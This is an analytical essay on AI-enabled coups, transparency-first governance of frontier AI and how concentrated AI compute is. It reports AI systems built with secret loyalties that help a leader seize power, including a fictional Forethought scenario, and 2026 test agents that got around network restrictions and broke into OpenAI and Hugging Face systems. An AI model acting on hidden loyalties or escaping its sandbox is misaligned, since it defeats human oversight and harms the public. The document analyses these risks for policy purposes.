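If capability doubles once a year, a company with a six-month lead has AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the AI 64 times as capable. These numbers are illustrative, since capability has no natural unit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers super-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. A small lead then becomes proportionally larger even if it stays the same length in months.

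This may not happen. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that automating AI research might speed up progress only slightly, or that the acceleration might fizzle out and let others catch up. Even a big lead in AI would not automatically give a group control of a country. Davidson told AXRP it was "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal systems already in the government or military. Without them, the group might have to build its own weapons quickly and in secret, which he admits depends on more speculative claims about superintelligent AI.

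The other two risk factors depend less on having a lead. Someone hiding a loyalty in an AI system has to be ahead of the auditors, but not necessarily of every rival company. A president whose army adopts obedient robots needs no lead. The argument is therefore more convincing about heads of state than about company executives, because heads of state already have formal authority over an army. Davidson knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own products to stage a coup. Such a company would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons and other suppliers to collude with it. AI could remove both obstacles, but only if the military had automated heavily and relied on one developer's systems.

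### Who could still stop it?

Rival developers could be a strong check on a company. Davidson thinks even two developers would provide much of the protection, because each could inspect the other's models for hidden loyalties and the military could use both. Rival developers would be a weaker check on a head of state, since the government decides what software runs on its robots.

Forethought also wants contracts that restrict how governments use AI, and argues that a government cannot change such terms on its own. A government can still switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to change its terms.

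Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and a president with an obedient army and civil service would have less reason to comply. But that president would first have to buy the AI systems and replace the staff while the courts still had some power. Judges could therefore do the most at the beginning, if someone could show them what was happening.

Soldiers would remain a check on a coup as long as they did most of the fighting. By Singh's logic, though, they might stand aside if they thought the coup had already succeeded, so an army could be vulnerable before it was fully automated. Secretly controlling a modern military would still be very hard. Davidson expects such a military to use hundreds of different AI systems, with contractors reviewing the designs and security staff already looking for foreign spies. He told AXRP that a company might be unable to gain control this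 way.

A company also could not tell its employees about a planned coup without the plan leaking. This check is strong today, but it would weaken as AI systems replaced the employees who would have known.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for the podcast, suggested that fear of the AI might deter a company. If its executives can build a system that deceives everyone else, they should worry that it is deceiving them too. Davidson was not persuaded, because he expects companies to deploy their models widely despite such doubts. But he agreed that the worry would make some of them hesitate.

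### Where the 10% comes from

Asked by Filan for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He thinks some of the necessary steps are fairly likely, for example that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want more power. He is less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as building in a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If each of these two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is

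$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

The other steps could fail too, which brings the total closer to 10%. If each of the two steps has a 30% chance, the product falls to 9%, and if each has a 60% chance, it rises to 36%. As he talked it through, Davidson wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government.

The description of another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, also gives 10%, this time over the next 30 years. This is the same person's guess, so it adds no independent support. History does not help much either, because coups in mature democracies are very rare and nobody has yet staged one with advanced AI. The 18% from Saeri and colleagues' expert panel is not comparable because it covered much more than coups.

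Davidson considers autocracies such as China and Russia to be at greater risk because their rulers already face few checks on their power.

### Fear of someone else's coup

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that a single company, individual or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others, as Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Altman runs one of the companies that could do this, so his rivals could raise the same concern about him, and governments could raise it about all of these companies.

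If everyone believes that someone else is about to seize power, seizing it first can look like self-defense. 80,000 Hours warns that publicizing the risk could "trigger a scramble for power" for this reason. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes the project's AI systems secretly loyal to himself. They eventually help him overthrow the president.

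Measures against one kind of coup can make another easier. Government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but it may give officials more control over the technology. A national project could end an unsafe race between companies, but it could also leave whoever ran it without competitors.

Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to limits while none of them knows who will end up on top. Agreement becomes less likely as the leaders pull ahead, because those most able to seize power will have the least to gain from limits. 80,000 Hours prefers measures that are hard for someone seeking power to misuse, such as audits and transparency. Even these could be misused, since an audit that only the president sees could show the president which company to take over. Forethought would also give such information to legislators from every major party,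 employees and independent experts.

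## Why visibility is said to come first

People can object to a secret loyalty or an unreleased model only if they know it exists. Many proposals for governing frontier AI therefore start with visibility and leave stronger powers for later. That order makes sense for only some rules, and it also suits the companies that would have to disclose the information.

### The argument as premises

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as something a person has. That person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by failing to do so. The definition covers people inside a developer as well as outside it. If the person works for a public body, it leads to an argument for visibility:

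1. A public body oversees a developer only if it can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop it and reverse it.
2. It cannot challenge, stop or reverse a decision it does not know about.
3. Outsiders cannot see much of what matters at a frontier developer, such as how it uses its strongest unreleased model.
4. So outsiders need visibility before they can have oversight.

The second premise is clearly true of a single decision, since nobody can halt a training run they don't know about. But it is less clearly true of whole classes of decisions, because a law can forbid a practice everywhere before anyone has detected a case of it.

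Detecting a problem also requires understanding what the facts mean. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The engineers worked inside the company and had full access, so a regulator reading the same logs might have taken longer.

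The delay matters most for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. The last part of the definition does not apply to these, and someone has to notice the problem before the decision takes effect.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want publication to come first for a more practical reason. A developer could publish the names of the people who can halt a training run next week, without anyone else's agreement. A contract giving an outsider the power to halt it would come later, and a law after that. This makes publication the easiest first step, which is a weaker claim than saying that nothing else can work without it. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in the way the paper recommends.)

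### From a 2023 white paper to OpenAI's blueprint

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an influential early version of the argument, applied to frontier AI. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to make developers comply. They noted that people often call information the "lifeblood" of governance, and that a regulator without it may aim at the wrong targets or choose tools that do not work. Regulators could get this information through voluntary or mandatory disclosure, audits or whistleblowers.

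Anderljung and colleagues wrote that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, but they also thought that regulatory authority can produce visibility. If developers needed a license to train a frontier model, the regulator would learn more about what they were building. Still, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and they worried that premature rules would burden research, including safety research.

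*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) made the stronger claim that without meaningful visibility, policymakers cannot determine what regulation should aim for. This goes too far, because a legislature can decide without reading any safety reports that no company should control the country's army.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, has also adopted this argument. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for US federal law published on June 2, 2026, states that "effective governance requires visibility". The company wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release once it had enough staff and expertise.

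OpenAI concedes that tests tied to releases may not show governments enough of what happens between releases, so it also proposes periodic examinations by independent assessors whom CAISI would certify. The assessors would look first at progress toward "recursive self-improvement", OpenAI's term for AI speeding up the development of AI, and at internal deployments of highly capable models. They would also examine the security of the models, how the company monitors its own systems, and how well its safeguards work.

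This would show outsiders much of what they need to know about capabilities but very little about who controls them. The blueprint mentions "governance structures" once, as something for an annual audit to check. OpenAI does not propose that developers disclose who owns them, how votes are divided or who appoints the directors. An assessor could report that an internal model was extremely capable and well secured without finding out which executives could override the safeguards.

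OpenAI has an obvious interest in these proposals. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. In a provision-by-provision markup of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) separates the "detection layer", the audits and disclosures, from the "consequence layer", the provisions for what happens to a developer that fails them. The consequence layer is the least developed part. Khan also points out that the deadline rule would weaken the regulator most when it was busiest.

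The measurements could favor the companies. Khan writes that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wants CAISI to create one with developers, who would also supply the data.

OpenAI's argument could still be right despite the company's interest in it, and parts of the blueprint would restrict OpenAI more than current policy does. The blueprint would make evaluations mandatory, whereas the White House order issued the day before relied on voluntary ones, and it rejects blanket protection from liability. Eight days later Anthropic, which has similar commercial interests, proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release. A developer can therefore accept the case for visibility and still think the regulator should do more than observe.

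### The information circle

A regulator's power to demand information usually covers only companies that meet some condition, such as having trained a model above a certain size. Kwon and Casper show that this becomes circular for models that a developer uses only internally. To establish that a company meets the condition, the regulator has to know how much compute the company has used, what its models can do and how it uses them. But the regulator cannot compel the company to reveal this until it has established that the condition is met. Released models don't cause the same difficulty, because users, researchers and rivals all talk about them.

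Legislatures create this circle by the way they write laws, so they can also break it. New York requires large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. The regulator therefore knows which companies to question, but not which internal systems to ask about, because a registration does not list them.

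A government can also question a whole industry at once. According to a memo by the research institute LawAI, the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, allows the US president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials have mostly used this power for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense.

In 2023 an executive order used the act to require ongoing reports from any company that was developing a powerful model or showed an intent to develop one, so the government did not have to prove that the model existed. The companies also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, a question about control that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out. President Trump later revoked the order. A president can end such a requirement as easily as impose it, because neither step needs a new law.

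Kwon and Casper suggest other solutions. A duty to report could begin once a company has used a fixed amount of compute to run a model. This threshold would be easier to verify than a test based on what the model does for the company, though it might not track the risk as well. Developers could also be required to keep logs for inspectors. Penalties for false reports would help only if someone could detect them, so Kwon and Casper consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

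The circle is less of an obstacle at the frontier than it appears. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, all well known. A legislature could require all five to answer the same questions without first proving anything about their models. In this respect, concentration makes oversight easier. The circle would still be an obstacle to overseeing a company that had kept its work quiet, or a well-known developer's internal system that nobody had thought to ask about.

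After AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports, backed by a power to investigate.

### What a warning is worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows when information helps a regulator. Suppose a dangerous concentration of control has a 10% chance of developing and would cause a harm of 100. The regulator can prevent all of that harm by intervening, at a cost of 20.

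If the regulator knows nothing more, it doesn't intervene, because intervening brings a certain loss of 20, while doing nothing has an expected loss of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$.

Now suppose that a reporting rule gives it a signal, which raises an alarm in 80% of dangerous cases and in 10% of harmless ones. If the regulator intervenes whenever there is an alarm, its expected loss is

$$20 \times (0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1) + 100 \times (0.1 \times 0.2) = 3.4 + 2 = 5.4$$

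The average loss from intervening is 3.4, and slightly more than half of the interventions are unnecessary. The expected harm from cases the signal misses is 2. The signal reduces the total loss by 4.6, so a reporting system that added more than 4.6 in losses of its own would not be worth having.

| Chance of danger | Information | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Do nothing | 10 |
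| 10% | Signal | Intervene after an alarm | 5.4 |
| 10% | Signal, but no power to intervene | None available | 10 |
| 10% | Alarm equally likely in both cases | Do nothing | 10 |
| 30% | None | Intervene | 20 |
| 30% | Signal | Intervene after an alarm | 12.2 |

The signal is worth nothing to a regulator that cannot intervene, and it loses most of its value if the regulator intervenes late. If a late intervention still costs 20 but prevents only half the harm, the signal reduces the expected loss from 10 to 9.4, so its value falls from 4.6 to 0.6.

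Concealment can also make the signal worthless. If a developer hides its activities so well that an alarm is equally likely in dangerous and harmless cases, an alarm gives the regulator no information. Partial concealment can be enough, because intervening is worthwhile only when the chance of danger exceeds 20%, which is the cost of intervening divided by the harm. An alarm normally raises the chance of danger from 10% to 47%. But if the signal detected fewer than 22.5% of dangerous cases and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the chance would remain below 20% even after an alarm. The signal would still carry some information, but not enough to justify intervening.

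### Is visibility a precondition?

When the chance of danger is 30%, the regulator should intervene even without a signal, so visibility is not a precondition for action. The signal is still useful, and it is worth more at 30% than at 10%, because it reduces the loss by 7.8, mostly by sparing the regulator unnecessary interventions. People who argue for visibility sometimes go from saying that it would help a great deal to saying that nothing can happen without it, but the example shows that the second claim does not follow from the first.

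The 30% estimate needs a basis, and estimates in this field are as rough as Davidson's 10% for a coup. That roughness favors getting more information, because the signal's value peaks at 11.2 when the regulator's best guess is exactly 20% and it has no idea whether to intervene.

The cost of acting also matters. If the intervention cost 5 instead of 20, a 10% chance of danger would justify it even without a signal. The case for waiting for evidence is therefore weakest for low-cost measures. A duty to report is one of these, and somebody has to decide to impose it before seeing what the reports contain.

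In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that governments will wait too long to regulate AI. They note that demands for stronger evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, which protected both industries. They think AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence about the risks. They want visibility early, but they don't think a lack of it justifies leaving an industry unregulated.

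Whether a rule needs measurement first depends on how it works. A rule that applies to models above a certain capability cannot operate until somebody can measure that capability. This is why Khan calls the missing benchmarks the foundation for the rest of OpenAI's blueprint. Some structural limits need no such measurement. To enforce a ban on cloud companies owning frontier developers, for example, a regulator would have to know who owned the shares.

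A government can also gain power over developers before the public can see anything. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote in 2026 that President Trump had taken control of frontier releases through what amounted to a licensing system, "in near-total secrecy" and without explicit authority from Congress. The administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who got early access and when the public could have it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, roughly 100 organizations had access under this process, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

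Officials in this position may have all the visibility they need, but legislators, courts and voters cannot check whether those officials are protecting the public or favoring particular companies. Giving the executive more information about developers would not fix this, so any proposal for visibility has to specify who will see the information.

### Seeing is not holding to account

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to AI companies. Disclosure may not be backed by any power to act on it, in which case exposing bad conduct changes nothing and may only make the public more cynical. A company can hide important facts by publishing too much, like an organization that answers a records request with hundreds of reams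 of paper. Disclosure also leaves ordinary people to find, interpret and act on the information, which few have the time or expertise to do.

US farm subsidies are an example of exposure without consequences. According to a research summary by GSDRC, public-interest groups publicized the payments and attracted much media attention, yet those to large agribusiness companies went up. The summary's explanation is that an institution is accountable only if somebody can impose a sanction or obtain compensation.

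Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can have consequences. Even a regulator with both information and power may fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. This is presumably why the definition of control includes having something to lose.

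A more serious worry is that transparency could replace stronger action. In *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, Zalnieriute (2021) argues that technology companies promote procedural questions about openness to divert attention from their substantive obligations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reviews related criticisms, including that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on, and that companies can easily game the rules.

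OpenAI's blueprint shows how the replacement could happen. Federal law would displace state laws on the same risks, so a state that found the federal system too weak could not add a power to block dangerous models. Khan describes a more immediate danger, which is that Congress could cancel the state laws at once while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. Until then, developers would be subject to neither the state laws nor a working federal system.

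Nobody knows what a legislature would have done without disclosure, so it is hard to show that disclosure has prevented stronger regulation. Disclosure can also lead to stronger rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older checks on power, from juries to product recalls, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The New York clearing house, for example, examined its member banks when rumors spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. It did this before the United States had a central bank, and supervision by law came later.

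This history is less reassuring than it sounds. The fifty examples are mechanisms that lasted long enough to become well known, so they cannot show how many first steps produced nothing further. From the start, the clearing house could also expel a bank, which is a stronger power than CAISI would have over a developer under OpenAI's plan.

Legislators can provide for both disclosure and enforcement in the same law. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal by the US advocacy group ARI, combines confidential reports to the government with binding standards, penalties and emergency orders that courts would promptly review. Under a law like this, a regulator that received an alarming report could act on it without first asking Congress for more power.

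## How concentrated computing power is

Outsiders can measure compute more easily than anything else a frontier developer has. Chips are physical goods, the companies that sell them publish accounts, and satellites can photograph the data centers. But the most detailed public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, and some of them depend on a leaked memo or guesswork. The figures can also make compute look concentrated or not, depending on whose chips one counts and what total one compares them with.

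### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's estimates start from chip sales revenue. Nvidia, for example, reported $102.3 billion in data center compute revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split this revenue among chip models, then uses estimated average prices to calculate how many chips Nvidia sold. Finally, it converts the chips into H100-equivalents.

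This method works best for Nvidia, which has also disclosed some shipment numbers. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, which have no known outside buyers and so no sales revenue on which to base an estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this method to estimate that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million.

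Nvidia does not name the buyers of these chips in its accounts, but it said that the five largest cloud companies and hyperscalers made up slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's reported capital spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending just as Meta was building more for AI, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

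Hyperscalers also pay less per chip. If they account for a share $h$ of Nvidia's sales and get a discount $d$, each dollar buys them more chips than the average dollar does, by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at about one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

Other owners' holdings are simpler to estimate. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. For CoreWeave, it uses the chip counts and power capacity that the company reports to investors.

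Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives them ranges and runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI reports the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range. This range depends on Epoch AI's assumptions, so if it has misjudged how wrong an analyst's estimate could be, the true figure can easily fall outside the range.

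### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An issue of its newsletter had put their share at about two thirds, up from about 60%, so the exact share is less certain than the fact that it rose.

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any single leading American hyperscaler, and their share has fallen over time.

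Counting sites instead of chips makes China's share look much larger. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report in which American companies run 87 "AI computing hubs", about two thirds of the world total, and Chinese companies run 39, which would be about 30%. Each hub counts once however many chips it holds, so the count is a better measure of how widely companies have built than of how much they can compute.

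### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so owning chips is different from using them. In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of the computing power that five developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, thousand H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
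| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% | Google's chips, and guesses about their allocation |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% | Meta's chips, and guesses about their allocation |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% | Company statements about its data centers |

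Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported 1.9 gigawatts of power for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates are close, so OpenAI's figure is probably the most reliable in the table.

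The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, although it would also have had good reason to find out the true figure. Reported spending suggests a wider gap between the two companies, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain why the gap in spending is wider.

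For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI begins with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, mostly to answer business customers, and 57% of the other half:

$$4.98 \times 0.69 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

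The plausible range is 20% to 61% for the 35% estimate and 40% to 81% for the 57% estimate, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less. The estimate for Meta is also uncertain, because Meta does not say how much of its compute goes to choosing posts and advertisements. Epoch AI puts the laboratory's share at about half, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy" and bases partly on off-hand remarks by analysts on a podcast.

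The figures for SpaceXAI also differ slightly, with 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the announcement, but this barely affects what follows.

### Three ways to work the index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. If participant $i$ has a share of $s_i$ percent, then

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores $100^2$, or 10,000, and $n$ equal participants score $10{,}000/n$. Squaring makes large participants count for more, so one company with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10% each add 400 in total.

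The 2023 US Merger Guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. The agencies call a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. The guidelines presume that a merger would harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

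If the five developers are the whole market, the shares in the table give

$$28.4^2 + 25.8^2 + 19.4^2 + 16.3^2 + 10.0^2 \approx 2{,}219$$

with unrounded shares. The market is highly concentrated by the 2023 standard, though it would not have been by the previous one.

Now suppose the market is all the AI compute in the world, about 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's share drops to 8.7% and SpaceXAI's to 3.1%, and the five together contribute

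$$8.7^2 + 7.9^2 + 6.0^2 + 5.0^2 + 3.1^2 \approx 208$$

The other users of compute would add something to this, but nobody has a full list of them.

For ownership, the published shares are 25% for Google and 71% for all five hyperscalers, which leaves 46% for the other four. The sum of squares is smallest if those four are equal, at 11.5% each, so the five contribute at least

$$25^2 + 4 \times 11.5^2 = 1{,}154$$

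They are not equal, so the true figure is higher. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5%, and no company owned more than Google. The most uneven split that fits these facts gives about 1,470. The remaining owners could add about 120 more if none is larger than CoreWeave, which Epoch AI puts at 852,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership is therefore moderately concentrated, between 1,154 and roughly 1,600.

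### The denominator decides

The same five developers, with the same chips, score 2,219 or 208 depending on how the market is defined. The higher figure is less informative than it looks. Five participants can never score below 2,000, the score when all five are equal, so counting only five developers guarantees a result above 1,800 however the chips are divided among them. The data determine only the remaining 219 points, which are few enough to show that the five are fairly similar in size.

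The wide ranges in the table hardly affect the conclusion. The market would be highly concentrated whether DeepMind had a million units or 2.5 million.

The low figure has its own flaw, because it divides chips in use by chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

| World total, million H100-equivalents | The five developers' share | Their contribution to the HHI |
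|---|---|---|
| 20 (sold) | 31% | 208 |
| 16 (running, one-quarter delay) | 38% | 325 |
| 12 (running, two-quarter delay) | 51% | 579 |

Correcting the mismatch can almost triple the contribution, but it stays far below 1,800.

The choice of denominator would matter if OpenAI and Anthropic merged. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If shares are measured among the five developers, the increase is about 1,105 points, and the merger would be presumed harmful under the guidelines. If they are measured against 20 million, the increase is about 104 points, just enough to count as significant, but the index would remain far below the 1,800 threshold.

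Antitrust lawyers choose a denominator by asking what customers could switch to, but for oversight it is more useful to ask who could use the chips to build a frontier model. The world total includes chips that recommend videos, run weaker models or sit in dozens of small clouds. A rival cannot readily gather these into one training project, so dividing by all of them makes the developers look less powerful than they are. Counting only the five developers makes the denominator too small, because Google or Meta could decide internally to move chips from advertising to its laboratory. It also leaves out every Chinese developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the explorer covers American companies first because Epoch's researchers know them better, though Epoch is also interested in leading Chinese laboratories.

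Ownership is the better measure of who could cut off a developer's supply. A score of 1,154 to 1,600 is fairly reassuring here, because a developer turned away by one cloud company could approach several others, if they had spare chips.

The two measures of use may also converge. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years. If they split that evenly, they would contribute 3,200 points even when measured against all the world's chips.

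### What the figures leave out

**Rented capacity.** OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership data, although they probably used 15% to 20% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Data on use include this capacity but go out of date quickly. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shifted the use of about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Applying this shift to the end-2025 figures raises the five-developer HHI from 2,219 to about 2,350, even though the chips' ownership is unchanged. Google, the largest owner, also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October, according to Epoch AI.

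Some rented compute is hard to assign to anyone. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control, and Epoch AI probably leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Those chips could amount to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Amazon and Google also run Claude for their customers, but Anthropic pays for that compute, so Epoch AI counts it in Anthropic's total. The two totals therefore include slightly different kinds of compute.

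**Joint ownership.** Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site. Epoch AI attributes the compute to Oracle. Outside investors also own part of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI credits entirely to SpaceX. An index of ownership has to give each chip to one company, even when several could affect what happens to it. (Cloud companies' investments in the developers are another link that it ignores.)

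**Smuggled chips.** The figure for Chinese companies excludes Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia recorded them as sales to other buyers, but counting them as Chinese-owned would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%. Even then, Chinese companies together would own about half as much computing power as Google. The figure also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

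**Efficiency.** H100-equivalents count only a chip's rated arithmetic speed, but serving an AI agent also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes a newer Epoch AI index for that kind of work. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's compute in H100-equivalents but 73% of its capacity for running agents. Developers with many Blackwells can therefore serve more users than their H100-equivalents suggest. H100-equivalents probably understate OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025, when about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The newer index is also theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the latest Blackwell systems delivered about half the predicted output.

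**Research and serving.** A developer can use its chips to build the next model or to serve customers, and only the first use directly speeds up its research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training that year, so the two companies were probably closer in research compute than in total compute. Epoch AI infers from a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research. Epoch calls this weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI may have led in total compute and not in research compute. Research compute is the better measure of who could automate AI research first, but no developer publishes it regularly.

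An index based on December 2025 data is also out of date, because Anthropic is now much larger. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. A regulator with current reports from the cloud companies could avoid most of this guesswork.

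### Chip design and manufacture

Chip supply is more concentrated than AI development. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia supplied 65.5% of new compute, or 2.96 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's chips supplied 976,000, AMD's 226,000, Amazon's 221,000 and Huawei's 132,000. These five suppliers' shares give an HHI of about 4,820, more than twice the score for developers. Nvidia's share accounts for nearly nine tenths of the suppliers' HHI.

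Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, Epoch AI reported in November. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total compute sold each quarter has also grown, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace held, TPUs were still only a little over a fifth of new compute in that quarter, the same share as at the end of 2025.

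Nearly all these designers depend on TSMC. Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American AI data centers, so the HHI for making those chips is above 2,500. If every leading AI chip goes through TSMC, as one analyst said, the HHI for leading chips is 10,000. High-bandwidth memory has three makers, so its HHI is at least 3,333.

TSMC also depends less on AI than AI does on TSMC, since AI chips bring in only about a third of its revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*).

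## What developers have and use internally

Outsiders can't tell how capable a developer's best model is from the number of chips the developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, released a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 with little more than 1% of Grok 4's training compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the estimates for Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 would have to be off by a combined factor of 86 for those two models to have used the same amount.

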